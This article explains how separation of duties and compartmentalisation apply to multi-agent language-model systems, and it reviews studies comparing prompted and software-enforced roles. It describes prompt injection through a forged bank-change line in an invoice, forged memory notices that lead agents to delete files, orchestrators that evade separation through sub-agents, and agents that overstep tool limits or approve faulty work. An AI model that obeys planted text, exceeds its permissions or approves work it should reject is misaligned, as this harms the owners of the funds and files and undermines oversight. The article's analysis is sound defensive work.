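# Separation of duties and information compartmentalisation in multi-agent language-model systems

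## What separation of duties and compartmentalisation mean for AI agents

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party holds all the permissions needed to complete it. Compartmentalisation means limiting each party to the information its role requires. Banks, auditors and intelligence agencies rely on both, and computer scientists have built them into shared computers since at least the 1970s. Both can now also be applied to multi-agent language-model systems, in which several language models work on one task in different roles.

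Dividing permissions and information between agents is attractive because nobody can yet guarantee how a language model will behave. If a system's safety rested on that division, its builders would have to trust each model less. How well this works in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which benefit is being considered.

### Paying a supplier with three agents

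A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with a role, a context and a set of tools. The context is all the text the model receives each time it is called: its instructions, the documents the program has supplied and the results of its earlier steps. Tools are functions that the program runs when the model's output requests them, such as searching a mailbox or sending money through a bank. The program adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the job as finished. So an agent affects the outside world only through its tools, and its only information is its context and what it learned in training.

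Suppose a company uses three such agents to pay its suppliers. A drafting agent reads incoming invoices and writes a payment order with a payee, an account number and an amount. A reviewer, meaning an agent that judges another agent's work, compares the order with the original purchase and the account number on file, then approves or rejects it. A releasing agent sends approved orders to the bank. An orchestrator, which can be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns these tasks and passes material between the agents. The reviewer can err by approving a faulty order (a false acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (a false rejection).

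The company could instead give one agent all the tools. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare the two designs in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. A lone agent needs a more capable underlying model because it has to understand every tool it might pick. They argue that this raises the chance of misaligned behaviour, in which the model pursues something its developers did not intend. Splitting the work among an orchestrator and specialised workers reduces the capability each agent needs, but adds the risk that the workers coordinate badly.

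Suppose an invoice arrives with an extra line in small print saying that the supplier has changed banks, that payment should go to the new account below, and that head office has already checked this. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stretch of text, and it may obey the line as if the company had written it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. If one agent held the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank tool, that line could be enough to make it send money to the new account. With three agents, the reviewer still has to approve the change, and the releasing agent never sees the invoice.

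Splitting drafting, approval and release among three agents is separation of duties, while keeping the invoice from the releasing agent is compartmentalisation. The two are often used together, but a company could have either without the other. It could let all three agents read the whole mailbox but give only one of them the bank tool, or it could hide the mailbox from a single agent that drafts, approves and releases payments.

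### Where the two principles come from

A clerk who enters invoices into the books should not also sign the cheques, because a dishonest clerk with both duties could invent a supplier and pay it. Separating the duties means the fraud needs a second person who is dishonest or careless. This rule is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards institute. An organisation must identify which duties need separating and set its system permissions to match. For instance, people who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit function. The stated aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Separation does much less once two of the parties cooperate.

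AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals. AC-6, on least privilege, also covers processes that act on a user's behalf, which is closer to what an agent is. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to agents through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), which proposes separate guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the federal government's term for AI. As of October 20, 2026, NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI.

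The computing versions of both principles are half a century old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for controlling who can use what on a shared machine. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different parties can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. They counted programs among the possible keyholders, so an AI agent that holds half of the authority to pay a supplier fits the original principle fairly well.

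Least privilege means giving each program and each user only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from a mistake, and they gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. In the payment system, removing the bank tool from the drafting agent achieves little if the agent can still reach the bank through a general command line. They also pointed out that one has to ask who can change the permissions, and who can decide who has that power. An agent that can edit its own configuration file can give itself any access the file controls.

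The same paper describes an early form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin or secrecy and blocking it from places its label does not permit. A system named ADEPT tracked the secrecy level of every input to a file and gave the output the highest of those levels. Saltzer and Schroeder described such systems as rare and their mechanisms as incomplete.

Much of this early work served military secrecy. A company paying invoices worries more about whether its records are correct than about who reads them. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had neglected this concern. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, summarises their proposal as separation of duties, an audit trail and well-formed transactions.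 A well-formed transaction is a change that users can make only through an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent. In the example, agents would change the ledger only by calling a function that records the payment and reduces the debt by the same amount, and that fails if no matching purchase exists.

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) formalised a form of compartmentalisation practised by financial firms whose analysts advise competing clients. Under this policy, an analyst's access depends on what they have already read. Each file belongs to a company, and companies that compete with one another form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a new file only if, for every file already read, the new one either concerns the same company or lies in a different class. A new analyst can therefore start with any file. After reading Oil Company-A's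 file, the analyst may read Bank-A's but not Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B's file, Oil Company-A's would be closed instead.

Rules on reading alone don't stop secrets from passing between competitors. If one analyst copies Oil Company-A's secrets into Bank-A's file, a colleague who has read Oil Company-B's file and may also read Bank-A's will have both oil companies' secrets. Brewer and Nash therefore barred anyone from writing to one company's file while able to read another company's undisguised information. They also proved that, under the wall, a class of five competing car makers needs at least five analysts for every file to be readable by at least one of them.

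Separate roles are easy to staff with agents, since a program can start a fresh copy of a model with an empty context. But separate agents don't guarantee that information stays separate. For ordinary software, Brewer and Nash applied the rule to the human user rather than to each program, because otherwise a user could read both rivals' files through two different programs. An orchestrator breaks the rule in the same way if it starts one agent for each of two competing suppliers and then takes both full reports into its own context, even though each agent sees only one supplier's information.

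### The organisational argument

Security engineers divide authority because someone might abuse it, whereas organisation theorists explain divided work by people's inability to think of everything. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described how decision makers cope when they do not know all the options and cannot compute the consequences, a condition he called bounded rationality. They settle for a satisfactory choice instead of the best one, replace broad goals with subgoals they can measure, and divide a decision among specialists connected by lines of communication and authority. He concluded that large organisations make sense only as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities".

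The theory predates the lecture. March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), devoted a chapter to cognitive limits and the division of work. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, used the same theory to explain why organisations that face more uncertain tasks take different forms. On Galbraith's account, routine work suits a hierarchy with narrow channels, while uncertain and interdependent work needs more sideways communication and more slack. Compartments that do no harm in invoice processing might therefore cripple an open-ended research task.

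In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) applies the argument to language models. Waites argues that a model with a limited context has limits much like a person's, so its builders should look for reliability in the structure around the model instead of assuming that each model is individually reliable. Waites built a document-writing system on this principle, the Perseverance Composition Engine, in which one reviewer can open the source documents and another cannot.

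Waites goes beyond March, Simon and Galbraith in arguing that compartmentalisation can be built into what an AI agent is able to do, whereas human institutions mostly rely on norms that somebody has to enforce. A bank tells its advisers not to talk to its traders, and a journal tells reviewers not to look up who wrote the manuscript, but both rules hold only as long as people comply. An agent whose program gives it no function for retrieving a document cannot retrieve it, whatever its instructions or incentives.

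This seems right about agents but somewhat unfair to human institutions, which also use controls that don't depend on compliance, such as safe-deposit boxes with two keys and file permissions on office computers. Agents differ in how much of their situation the software controls. An employee remembers last week's meeting and can chat with a trader in the corridor. An agent's program assembles its whole context and carries all its messages, so a builder can in principle list every channel through which information might arrive. The builder still has to get the list right, and the model brings whatever it learned in training to every role.

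The analogy also has weaknesses that its proponents acknowledge. Xian and colleagues argue for organisational principles but want "machine-compatible" ones, because language-model agents do not keep to their roles consistently over long exchanges and standard theories of organisation were not made for such members. Simon's own evidence shows a drawback of specialisation. He and a colleague asked business executives to identify a company's main problem from a written case. The sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, and the manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. A reviewer that sees only account numbers might likewise approve an order for goods that nobody needed.

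### Prompting, training and enforcement

The company in the example wants its drafting agent never to send money. It can try to get this in three ways.

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to prepare payment orders but never release them. This is a prompted control, a limit stated in the agent's instructions that holds only if the model complies. The agent still has access to the bank tool, and its instructions are in the same context as the invoice with its line about the new account. The model may well follow the company's instruction most of the time, but the company has no assurance that it will do so when an invoice contains more persuasive wording, and the company may not learn of the failure until the money has gone.

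A training-based approach changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it is more likely to behave as intended. Developers might show the model thousands of invoices with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. The improvement applies wherever the model is used, including in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. However, training only reduces how often the model fails. If the trained model follows one planted instruction in a thousand instead of one in ten, an attacker who sends several thousand invoices should still expect a few successes.

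An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model imposes regardless of what the model outputs. Here the company removes the bank tool from the drafting agent and keeps the bank credential in a separate process that only the releasing agent can call. Even if the injected line persuades the drafting agent to request a payment, no payment is made. This assumes that the software is sound. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in attempts to break into many different systems, testers had always found a way to get unauthorised information, and they offered their principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws".

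Enforcement has a narrower reach than it may appear to have. Software can verify that the reviewer approved an order, but it cannot in general verify that the reviewer was right to. The drafting agent can still write the fraudster's account number into a perfectly permitted draft. What happens next depends on a product of two rates:

P(bad payment) = P(bad draft) × P(approval, given that bad draft)

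In an invented example, 2 in 100 poisoned invoices produce a bad draft and the reviewer approves 1 in 10 of those drafts, so 2 in 1,000 poisoned invoices lead to a payment. The reviewer's approval rate has to be measured on drafts that fooled the first agent, though. If the reviewer reads the same invoice and runs on the same model, the line that fooled the first agent may fool the reviewer nearly every time, and the rate of bad payments rises back towards 2 in 100. Training can lower both agents' error rates, which is one reason to treat it as a complement to enforcement and not only as an alternative. Some checks, such as comparing the account number with the one on file, need only a few lines of ordinary code and no model.

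Enforced limits can also block legitimate work. If a supplier changes banks, for example, an agent under a prompted rule might recognise the exception and deal with it, whereas an enforced block stops the payment until someone with the right permission steps in. A company probably wants that behaviour for payments, but a fair comparison of controls still has to count the legitimate tasks each one prevents as well as the attacks.

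### Three claims

People who recommend divided systems tend to make three claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that enforcement blocks forbidden actions. Researchers can test it by having the drafting agent request a payment and checking whether any money moves. If the builders have covered every route to the bank, the claim is almost guaranteed to hold, so the informative results are the routes they missed and the ordinary work they blocked by accident.

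The claim that division makes the work better, with fewer wrong amounts and fewer invented facts, must be tested separately, because a system could block every forbidden action and still pay the wrong sum every week. Xian and colleagues call an organisational principle constructive if the system's average performance over a set of tasks is higher with it than with a baseline principle. The result therefore depends on the baseline. Three agents that pass a draft back and forth use more computation than one agent working once, so a fair test gives the single agent the same number of attempts. To isolate the effect of enforcement, the test should also include the same three roles with their limits only written into the prompts. Waites describes the case studies of the document-writing system as illustrative observations, not controlled experiments, so they do not settle whether division improved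 that system's work.

The most ambitious claim is that structure makes up for badly aligned models. Waites begins from the risk of misaligned individuals but then relies heavily on bounded rationality, which is a theory about limited ability. A clerk who steals calls for different safeguards from one who overlooks things, because the thief studies what the reviewer checks and tries to get around it. The accounting tradition does deal with thieves, but it assumes they do not collude, and it is unclear what that assumption means when one model fills all three roles with the same dispositions. Supporting this claim would require experiments that put a model known to misbehave into one or more of the roles, give it a reason to get around the others, and measure how much harm still results.

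## Enforcing roles through tool and file permissions

Testing whether enforcement blocks forbidden actions requires an exact statement of what the permissions should prevent. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, supply one. A separation policy lists the n permissions that a sensitive task requires and sets a number k between 2 and n. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all n permissions between them. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 users:

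perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

### Counting who holds what

In the payment system, the task needs three permissions: drafting an order, approving it and releasing the money. If each of the three agents holds one permission, no two of them can complete the task, so the policy holds for k = 3. If the company also lets the drafting agent approve orders, to save time on small invoices, the drafting and releasing agents together hold all three permissions, and the policy fails for k = 3.

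The policy still holds for k = 2, since neither agent has every permission. But it gives poor protection when the releasing agent sends every approved order. A company that wants no agent to approve its own draft needs a second policy, with k = 2, that covers only drafting and approving. Li and colleagues also use two policies in an example from Clark and Wilson, where a purchase has four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice, confirming delivery and authorising payment. One policy requires at least three people to take part, and the other stops anyone from both ordering the goods and authorising payment.

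The company can apply such a policy statically or dynamically. Static separation fixes the permissions in advance, so an agent that can draft orders can never approve them. Dynamic separation lets two identical agents both draft and approve orders, but the software keeps a history of each order and stops an agent from approving one it drafted. Static separation needs no history, but it can fail when permissions change. In Li and colleagues' example, an employee named Bob places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An agent whose tools change in the middle of a task could get around the policy in the same way.

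Business software usually implements static separation through roles, which are bundles of permissions. An administrator declares two roles mutually exclusive, and the software refuses to give both to one user. Li and colleagues stress that mutual exclusion is a means of separating duties and can fail to separate them. If an administrator later adds permission to approve and release to the drafting role, one user can do everything without breaking the exclusion rule. A weaker rule only stops a user from activating both roles in the same session. It doesn't separate duties at all, because the user can do half the job in one session and the other half in the next.

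Checking a policy directly is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With k = 2, though, the software only has to check each user's permissions in turn, and a system with a dozen agents is easy to check for any k. The practical difficulty is identifying all the permissions the platform grants, which may exceed those in the role description. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines agents on shared infrastructure whose technical permissions are broader than their written assignments, so that only process, review and convention keep them to their own work. Such agents may have no separation of duties under Li and colleagues' definition.

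### When one agent controls the others

Li and colleagues also assume that permissions are unrelated, so that holding one never implies holding another. Permission to start other agents breaks this assumption. Suppose an orchestrator holds none of the three payment permissions, but can start all three payment agents and write their instructions. It can tell the first agent to draft a payment to a new account, tell the second that head office has cleared the change, and tell the third to send the money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, describes how an agent without a permission can configure and launch another agent that has it. The session rule fails for the same reason, with the orchestrator as the user and the agents as its sessions.

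The natural repair is to count permissions over whoever controls the agents:

effective(u) = perms(u) ∪ perms(every agent that u can start or instruct, directly or through others)

By this count, the payment system fails even for k = 2, because the orchestrator alone covers all three permissions. The count is deliberately pessimistic. A reviewer model may well refuse a suspicious instruction, but the count ignores this because nothing enforces the refusal. If the orchestrator is instead a fixed program that runs the same three steps with prompts the company wrote, no agent covers all three permissions, and the concern is whoever can edit the program.

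Agent products often give added agents the same authority as the main agent. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI), Gemini CLI (from Google) and OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a credentials file, and identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each one in each of 13 configurations. In two of Codex's modes, 279 of the 597 reachable outcomes required both the main agent and a reviewer, who was a person in one mode and a model in the other. In Codex's Full Access mode, the main agent could reach all 599 alone. Helper agents that Codex started inherited the main agent's permissions. In OpenCode's standard mode, even the helper intended for exploring code could reach every outcome that the main agent could.

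Chen and colleagues' measure of separation counts each reviewer as a separate participant, however careless or dependent the reviewer is. A reviewer that the orchestrator starts and briefs would therefore still raise the measure. However, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other, a weakness that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also notes.

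Software can limit the permissions one agent passes to another. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, an agent can issue permissions to its children but never to itself. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a child's permissions can be narrower than its parent's but never broader, so a worker that only formats a confidential contract need not inherit all the orchestrator's permissions for it. Limits passed between agents only as text are less reliable. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% to 19.8% of tasks as a hierarchy of supervising agents grew from one level to three.

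Narrowing a worker's permissions limits the damage it can do, but it doesn't separate duties. If all the workers' permissions come from the orchestrator, the orchestrator has to hold permission to draft, approve and release. The permission to approve has to come from elsewhere, for instance a separate process that starts the reviewer with instructions the orchestrator can't edit.

### Choosing which tools an agent sees

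Software can first enforce a role when it chooses which tools to give the model. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the agent's program requests a list of tools from a server and passes their descriptions to the model. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that the program normally takes this list on trust, so an agent connected to a mailbox to search messages may also receive a tool that deletes them all. Metere proposes a short list of allowed tools for each server, with the program blocking any other call before it sends anything over the network. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) suggests limiting tools by role, then giving each step of a plan only the permitted tools it needs.

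*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared hiding tools with telling the model not to use them. The study used 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 requests to tempt an agent into using a tool from a domain outside its role. Equal numbers of requests asked for the forbidden operation outright, implied it, claimed special authority, and led up to it with a harmless first step. Each model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, except when the software hid the forbidden tools. The table gives the share of requests on which each model chose a forbidden tool.

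| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models without guidance had not been told which tools were off limits, so their rates don't measure disobedience. The paper's abstract says those rates occurred despite explicit instructions, which doesn't match its description of the experiment. The middle column is the fair measure of a prompted control, because there the prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited the rest. Compliance with this allowlist varied a great deal between models and kinds of request. On requests that claimed special authority, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the allowlist. Qwen's rate rose slightly with the allowlist, from 52% to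 58%, on requests that only implied the forbidden operation.

The 0% was guaranteed because a model that picks from a list can't pick a tool that isn't on it. Running the 200 requests could only have exposed a bug in the filter. Uppala also forced the models to choose a tool every time, which probably inflates the rates in the other two columns because a model couldn't decline. An agent with only analytics tools, asked for a refund, therefore had to call one of them, and the study counted this as a success. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the 4% to 37% range is weak evidence of current failure rates.

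In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline requests and gave them ordinary work. On 140 requests that the permitted tools could satisfy, hiding the other tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the prompted allowlist to 82.1%. It lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6% and left Claude Haiku's almost unchanged, at 18.6% against 19.3%. The filter never refused a permitted call, so Qwen's drop seems to come from how the model reacted to the changed tool list.

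Another 100 requests could not be completed with the permitted tools. Hiding the non-permitted tools raised the share of these requests on which Qwen called no tool from 35% to 86%. The share rose from 13% to 29% for Llama and stayed at 99% for Claude Haiku. Even with those tools hidden, Llama called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job on 71 of the 100 requests.

Filtering added little delay on the single machine Uppala tested, a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Uppala estimates that writing an allowlist for 500 tools into the prompt would take about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The filter does not help if an agent can delegate to another agent with broader permissions, a case Uppala lists as outside the study's scope.

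### Checking each call

A model can output the name of a tool it was never shown, either by guessing or because planted text included it. Uppala's filter therefore checks permission again when a call arrives. A check at this point can also examine how the agent is trying to use the tool. For example, a drafting agent may need to create payment orders, but only up to a certain amount.

The check can also cover the tool's output. Lee and Lee (2026) tested this in *Subjects, Not Authors*, in a setting where organisations exchange trade documents under agreements that protect certain fields. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the duty to protect them was only stated in the prompt, and in none of 105 when software applied that duty to the tool call and its result. But sensitive values that appeared outside the named fields got through in all 7 cases. An account number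 typed into a comments box, for example, would also get through.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied what happens when the model itself must decide which of two conflicting instructions has authority. The agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Its stored memory held both a record that a project directory must be kept and a forged notice ordering a cleanup. Leong tested 50 versions of the notice on a simulated file system, running each ten times on 29 models, for a total of 14,294 valid trials.

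The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The rule Leong fixed in advance counted only delete calls that named the protected directory, which gave an average rate of 1.21%. Many calls named the parent directory instead, which on a real computer would normally remove the protected one too. Counting those as well gives 12.9%, and counting every delete call gives 20.2%. Leong chose the middle definition after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but it still seems the most sensible of the three because the owner loses the project whichever of the two directories the command names. The paper's first version reported only the 1.21%, and the October 2026 revision corrects this.

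In a separate run on 15 models, the instructions prohibited deletion outright, and the models made delete calls in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, made 120 of those calls. This run also used different forged notices, so it can't show how much the prohibition itself helped. A builder would struggle to anticipate how a notice's wording affects the result. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a notice full of markers such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" but deleted files in 84% of trials after a calm request for routine maintenance.

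Leong then moved the decision into software and ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox with three models. The program attached a cryptographic tag to each genuine memory record and rejected all 750 records with missing, wrong, expired or reused tags before any model ran. For deletions, it issued permits limited to one folder, kept them hidden from the model, and checked the path in each call against the permit. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and every attempt failed. Because the checks are deterministic, Leong describes the trials as a test that the code works correctly on real model output, not an estimate of how well the checks would withstand a determined attacker.

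The software offered little protection inside the permitted folder. When a correctly tagged record carried a malicious request to delete files there, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials. The software could check whether the agent was allowed to delete the files, but not whether anybody wanted them deleted.

### Limiting files and networks

Checking calls one by one works badly for very general tools. A command line offers so many ways to delete a file that a rule written for one will miss others. Chen and colleagues found commands in both Codex and OpenCode that bypassed the rule meant to send them for review. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, which still blocked deletions outside the working folder. OpenCode had no sandbox around its command line, so the agent could delete files outside the working folder without anyone's approval. Chen and colleagues reported the problems privately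 to both developers in September 2026.

A container is a common form of sandbox that gives a process its own view of the computer's files and network. The builder mounts only the folders that the role needs, some of them read-only. The reviewer in the payment system could have read-only access to the purchase records and no network connection. Rewording a command would not give it access to other files, because they aren't in the container.

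Blocking an agent's file editor does little if the agent can still use the command line. OpenCode's planning mode does this, and Chen and colleagues found that it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the standard mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, which reduced the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. However, an agent that has to run programs to do its job couldn't work under that restriction.

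*L3M* shows how to divide such a job between two agents, one that builds a program and one that runs it. Neither has network access. The builder can't run the finished program, although its build instructions do execute inside its own sandbox. The runner receives the program with a digital fingerprint, can't alter the program, and can write only to a fresh output folder. A harmful program therefore has to pass from the builder to the runner before it can run, and even then it can't send anything out over a network.

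File limits fail when the software is wrong about where a path leads. In Leong's sandbox, 34 of the 83 outside attempts used symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location. The check blocked all 34 because it followed each link before deciding; a check that read only the text of the path would have allowed them. Shared folders can also undermine file limits. If the drafting agent can write to the folder from which the reviewer reads purchase records, it can alter the evidence the reviewer uses to check its work.

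### Separate credentials and who sets the rules

Only the releasing agent's process should hold the bank key, because any other agent whose container has network access may still be able to contact the bank. Using separate keys instead of a shared one also makes it possible to tell from the bank's logs which agent acted.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes several ways this protection can fail. A bearer credential works for anyone who presents it, so an attacker who copies the releasing agent's key from a log can use it from another machine. A helper agent may hold a key with a much wider scope than its task requires, and whoever compromises the helper gets all of that access. Planted text can also lead an agent to misuse its own key in a way that looks legitimate to the bank. Keeping the key in a process that never shows it to the model makes theft harder, and tying each approval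 to one exact payment limits misuse.

All these controls depend on a policy that somebody has to write and maintain. Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft such a policy but must never be able to put it into force. In their design, the system issues the approval needed for publication only after a person has reviewed the draft. The reviewer has to check more than the policy's text. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which changed only how a field was classified. All six altered what the software would authorise, yet they passed an automatic comparison of the old and new policies. Uppala's filter would be vulnerable to the same kind of change, because relabelling a refund tool from payments to analytics would give it to every analytics agent without changing the access policy.

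## A controlled comparison of prompted and enforced roles

Uppala's experiment covered single tool choices, so it can't show how enforced roles affect a whole task. TeamBench, a benchmark that Yubin Kim and colleagues at MIT and Google released in May 2026, tests this on tasks such as fixing bugs, repairing data pipelines and responding to security incidents. It has 851 task templates, 650 of them based on bug reports from public software projects. A fixed program, the grader, runs checks on the finished work. The score is the share of checks that succeed, and a run normally passes only if all of them do.

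### Three roles in separate containers

Each team has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier, which is TeamBench's name for a reviewer. Each role runs in its own container, with these permissions:

| Permission | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read a short brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the code and data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the code and data | No | Yes | No |
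| Run commands | No | Yes | No |
| Write test logs | No | Yes | No |
| Read test logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the final verdict | No | No | Yes |

The Planner reads the specification and sends the Executor a plan. The Executor does the work, and the Verifier compares the result with the specification and writes a verdict of pass or fail.

The design aims to stop any one role from holding all three of these permissions: reading the specification, changing the work and certifying it. In Li and colleagues' terms, the policy on those permissions holds for k = 2 but fails for k = 3, because the Executor and the Verifier hold all three between them. The Verifier can't run tests, so it relies on reading the code and on logs that the Executor wrote. The agent under review therefore supplies part of the evidence.

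To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues compared five conditions:

- Solo: one agent with every permission.
- Restricted: one agent that can't read the full specification.
- No Plan: an Executor and a Verifier.
- No Evaluate: a Planner and an Executor.
- Full: all three roles.

The Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) combines three of these scores:

TNI = (Full − Restricted) / max(ε, Solo − Restricted)

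The denominator is what a single agent gains from reading the specification, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the Restricted agent scores 0.40, the Solo agent 0.80 and the team 0.70. The index is then 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, so the team recovered three quarters of that gain even though its Executor never read the specification. A value above 1 means the team beat the Solo agent. On one task, a build in several programming languages, the scores were 0.10, 0.45 and 1.00, in the same order. The formula gives about 2.6, but TeamBench lists 2.00, possibly because it caps the index.

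The index makes sense only if the full specification helps, but six of the 13 models on the benchmark's 90-task leaderboard passed more tasks without it. GPT-5.4 passed 35.6% of tasks without it and 12.2% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27.8% without it and 7.8% with it. Extra information shouldn't hurt that much, so something else about the Solo runs probably lowered these scores. A team's lead over a Solo agent on this leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that teamwork helped.

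### Similar pass rates, different behaviour

Kim and colleagues compared prompted and enforced roles on 25 tasks with models from three providers, running each task twice per provider and condition. In the first condition, only the prompts set the agents' roles. The second added the container limits, and the third kept those limits but had the agents share one history of the run. Of the 450 planned runs, 400 were valid. The table leaves out the shared-history condition.

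| | Prompts only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Pass rate | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Average share of turns that broke a role | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Verifier attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Executor planning events | 261 | 416 |

The difference in pass rates was not significant (adjusted p = 0.907), but each pass rate has a 95% interval of about eight points either way, so the two designs could still differ by several points. The shared-history teams passed 48.0% of their valid runs, but 48 of their 150 planned runs were missing, mostly because of a quota problem with Gemini 3 Flash. Counting the missing runs as failures lowers their pass rate to 32.7%, so the value of a shared history remains unclear.

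Enforcement reduced the Verifier's attempts to edit code by a factor of 3.6, and the remaining attempts could not succeed. But the share of turns that broke a role hardly changed, and the planned test of role compliance found no significant difference. The Executor did more of the planning, so the combined count of Verifier edit attempts and Executor planning fell only from 517 to 488.

That shift makes sense because a container can withhold write access to a folder but can't stop an agent from planning, which only requires generating text. The Executor may also have had to plan, since it couldn't read the specification and had to fill the gaps in the Planner's message. The shift is still an improvement for separation of duties, because an Executor that plans still needs separate approval, while a Verifier that edits the code and then approves it has approved its own work.

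A pass rate does not show this difference. In the payment system, a reviewer might correct the account number on an order and then approve the corrected order. The supplier gets the right amount and the run counts as a success, but one agent has both written and approved a payment. If an attacker later fools that reviewer, no other agent checks the change. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, found a similar gap when they examined whole runs on 210 tasks, not just final answers. Systems that completed a task had often used resources or passed on information without permission.

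Agents with prompted roles do each other's work fairly often, at least when the models are small. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in 42.7% of tasks in one software-writing system and 25.3% in another, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Another controlled comparison also found that enforcement changed behaviour without improving results. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave competition mathematics problems to teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. In the enforced version, the Planner had to write its message in a format with no field for a final answer. The Planner never gave one, but it could still solve the problem, and a model acting as judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds.

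Compared with prompted roles, enforced roles changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.5 and +1.8 percentage points for the three models tested, and only the 2.3-point loss was significant. Between 8% and 17% of the enforced runs never finished because the agents kept producing messages that broke the required format. Excluding those runs would have produced a significant gain for all three models. Comparisons of enforced systems therefore need to count the runs that enforcement prevents from finishing.

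Enforcement made a much clearer difference to a limit that applied to the whole team. One TeamBench task allows the team 20 command runs in total. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, ran it with GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the original study. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, with a median of 70 commands. Showing teams the live count lowered the median to 29, but four of the five still exceeded the limit. When the software blocked any further commands after the twentieth, no team exceeded it, and the average score was about the same (0.874, against 0.860 for ordinary teams).

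Each command seemed reasonable to the agent that ran it, and no agent was responsible for the total. The software also has to count the right thing. In an earlier trial, Heng used a guard that tracked a separate budget ledger inside the task, and the teams issued between 22 and 67 commands.

### What the Verifier's approval was worth

TeamBench's evidence on reviewers comes from a larger set of runs, in which Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three models to the three roles. The 27 resulting teams each attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 had both a verdict and a grader score.

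| Verifier | Faulty work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

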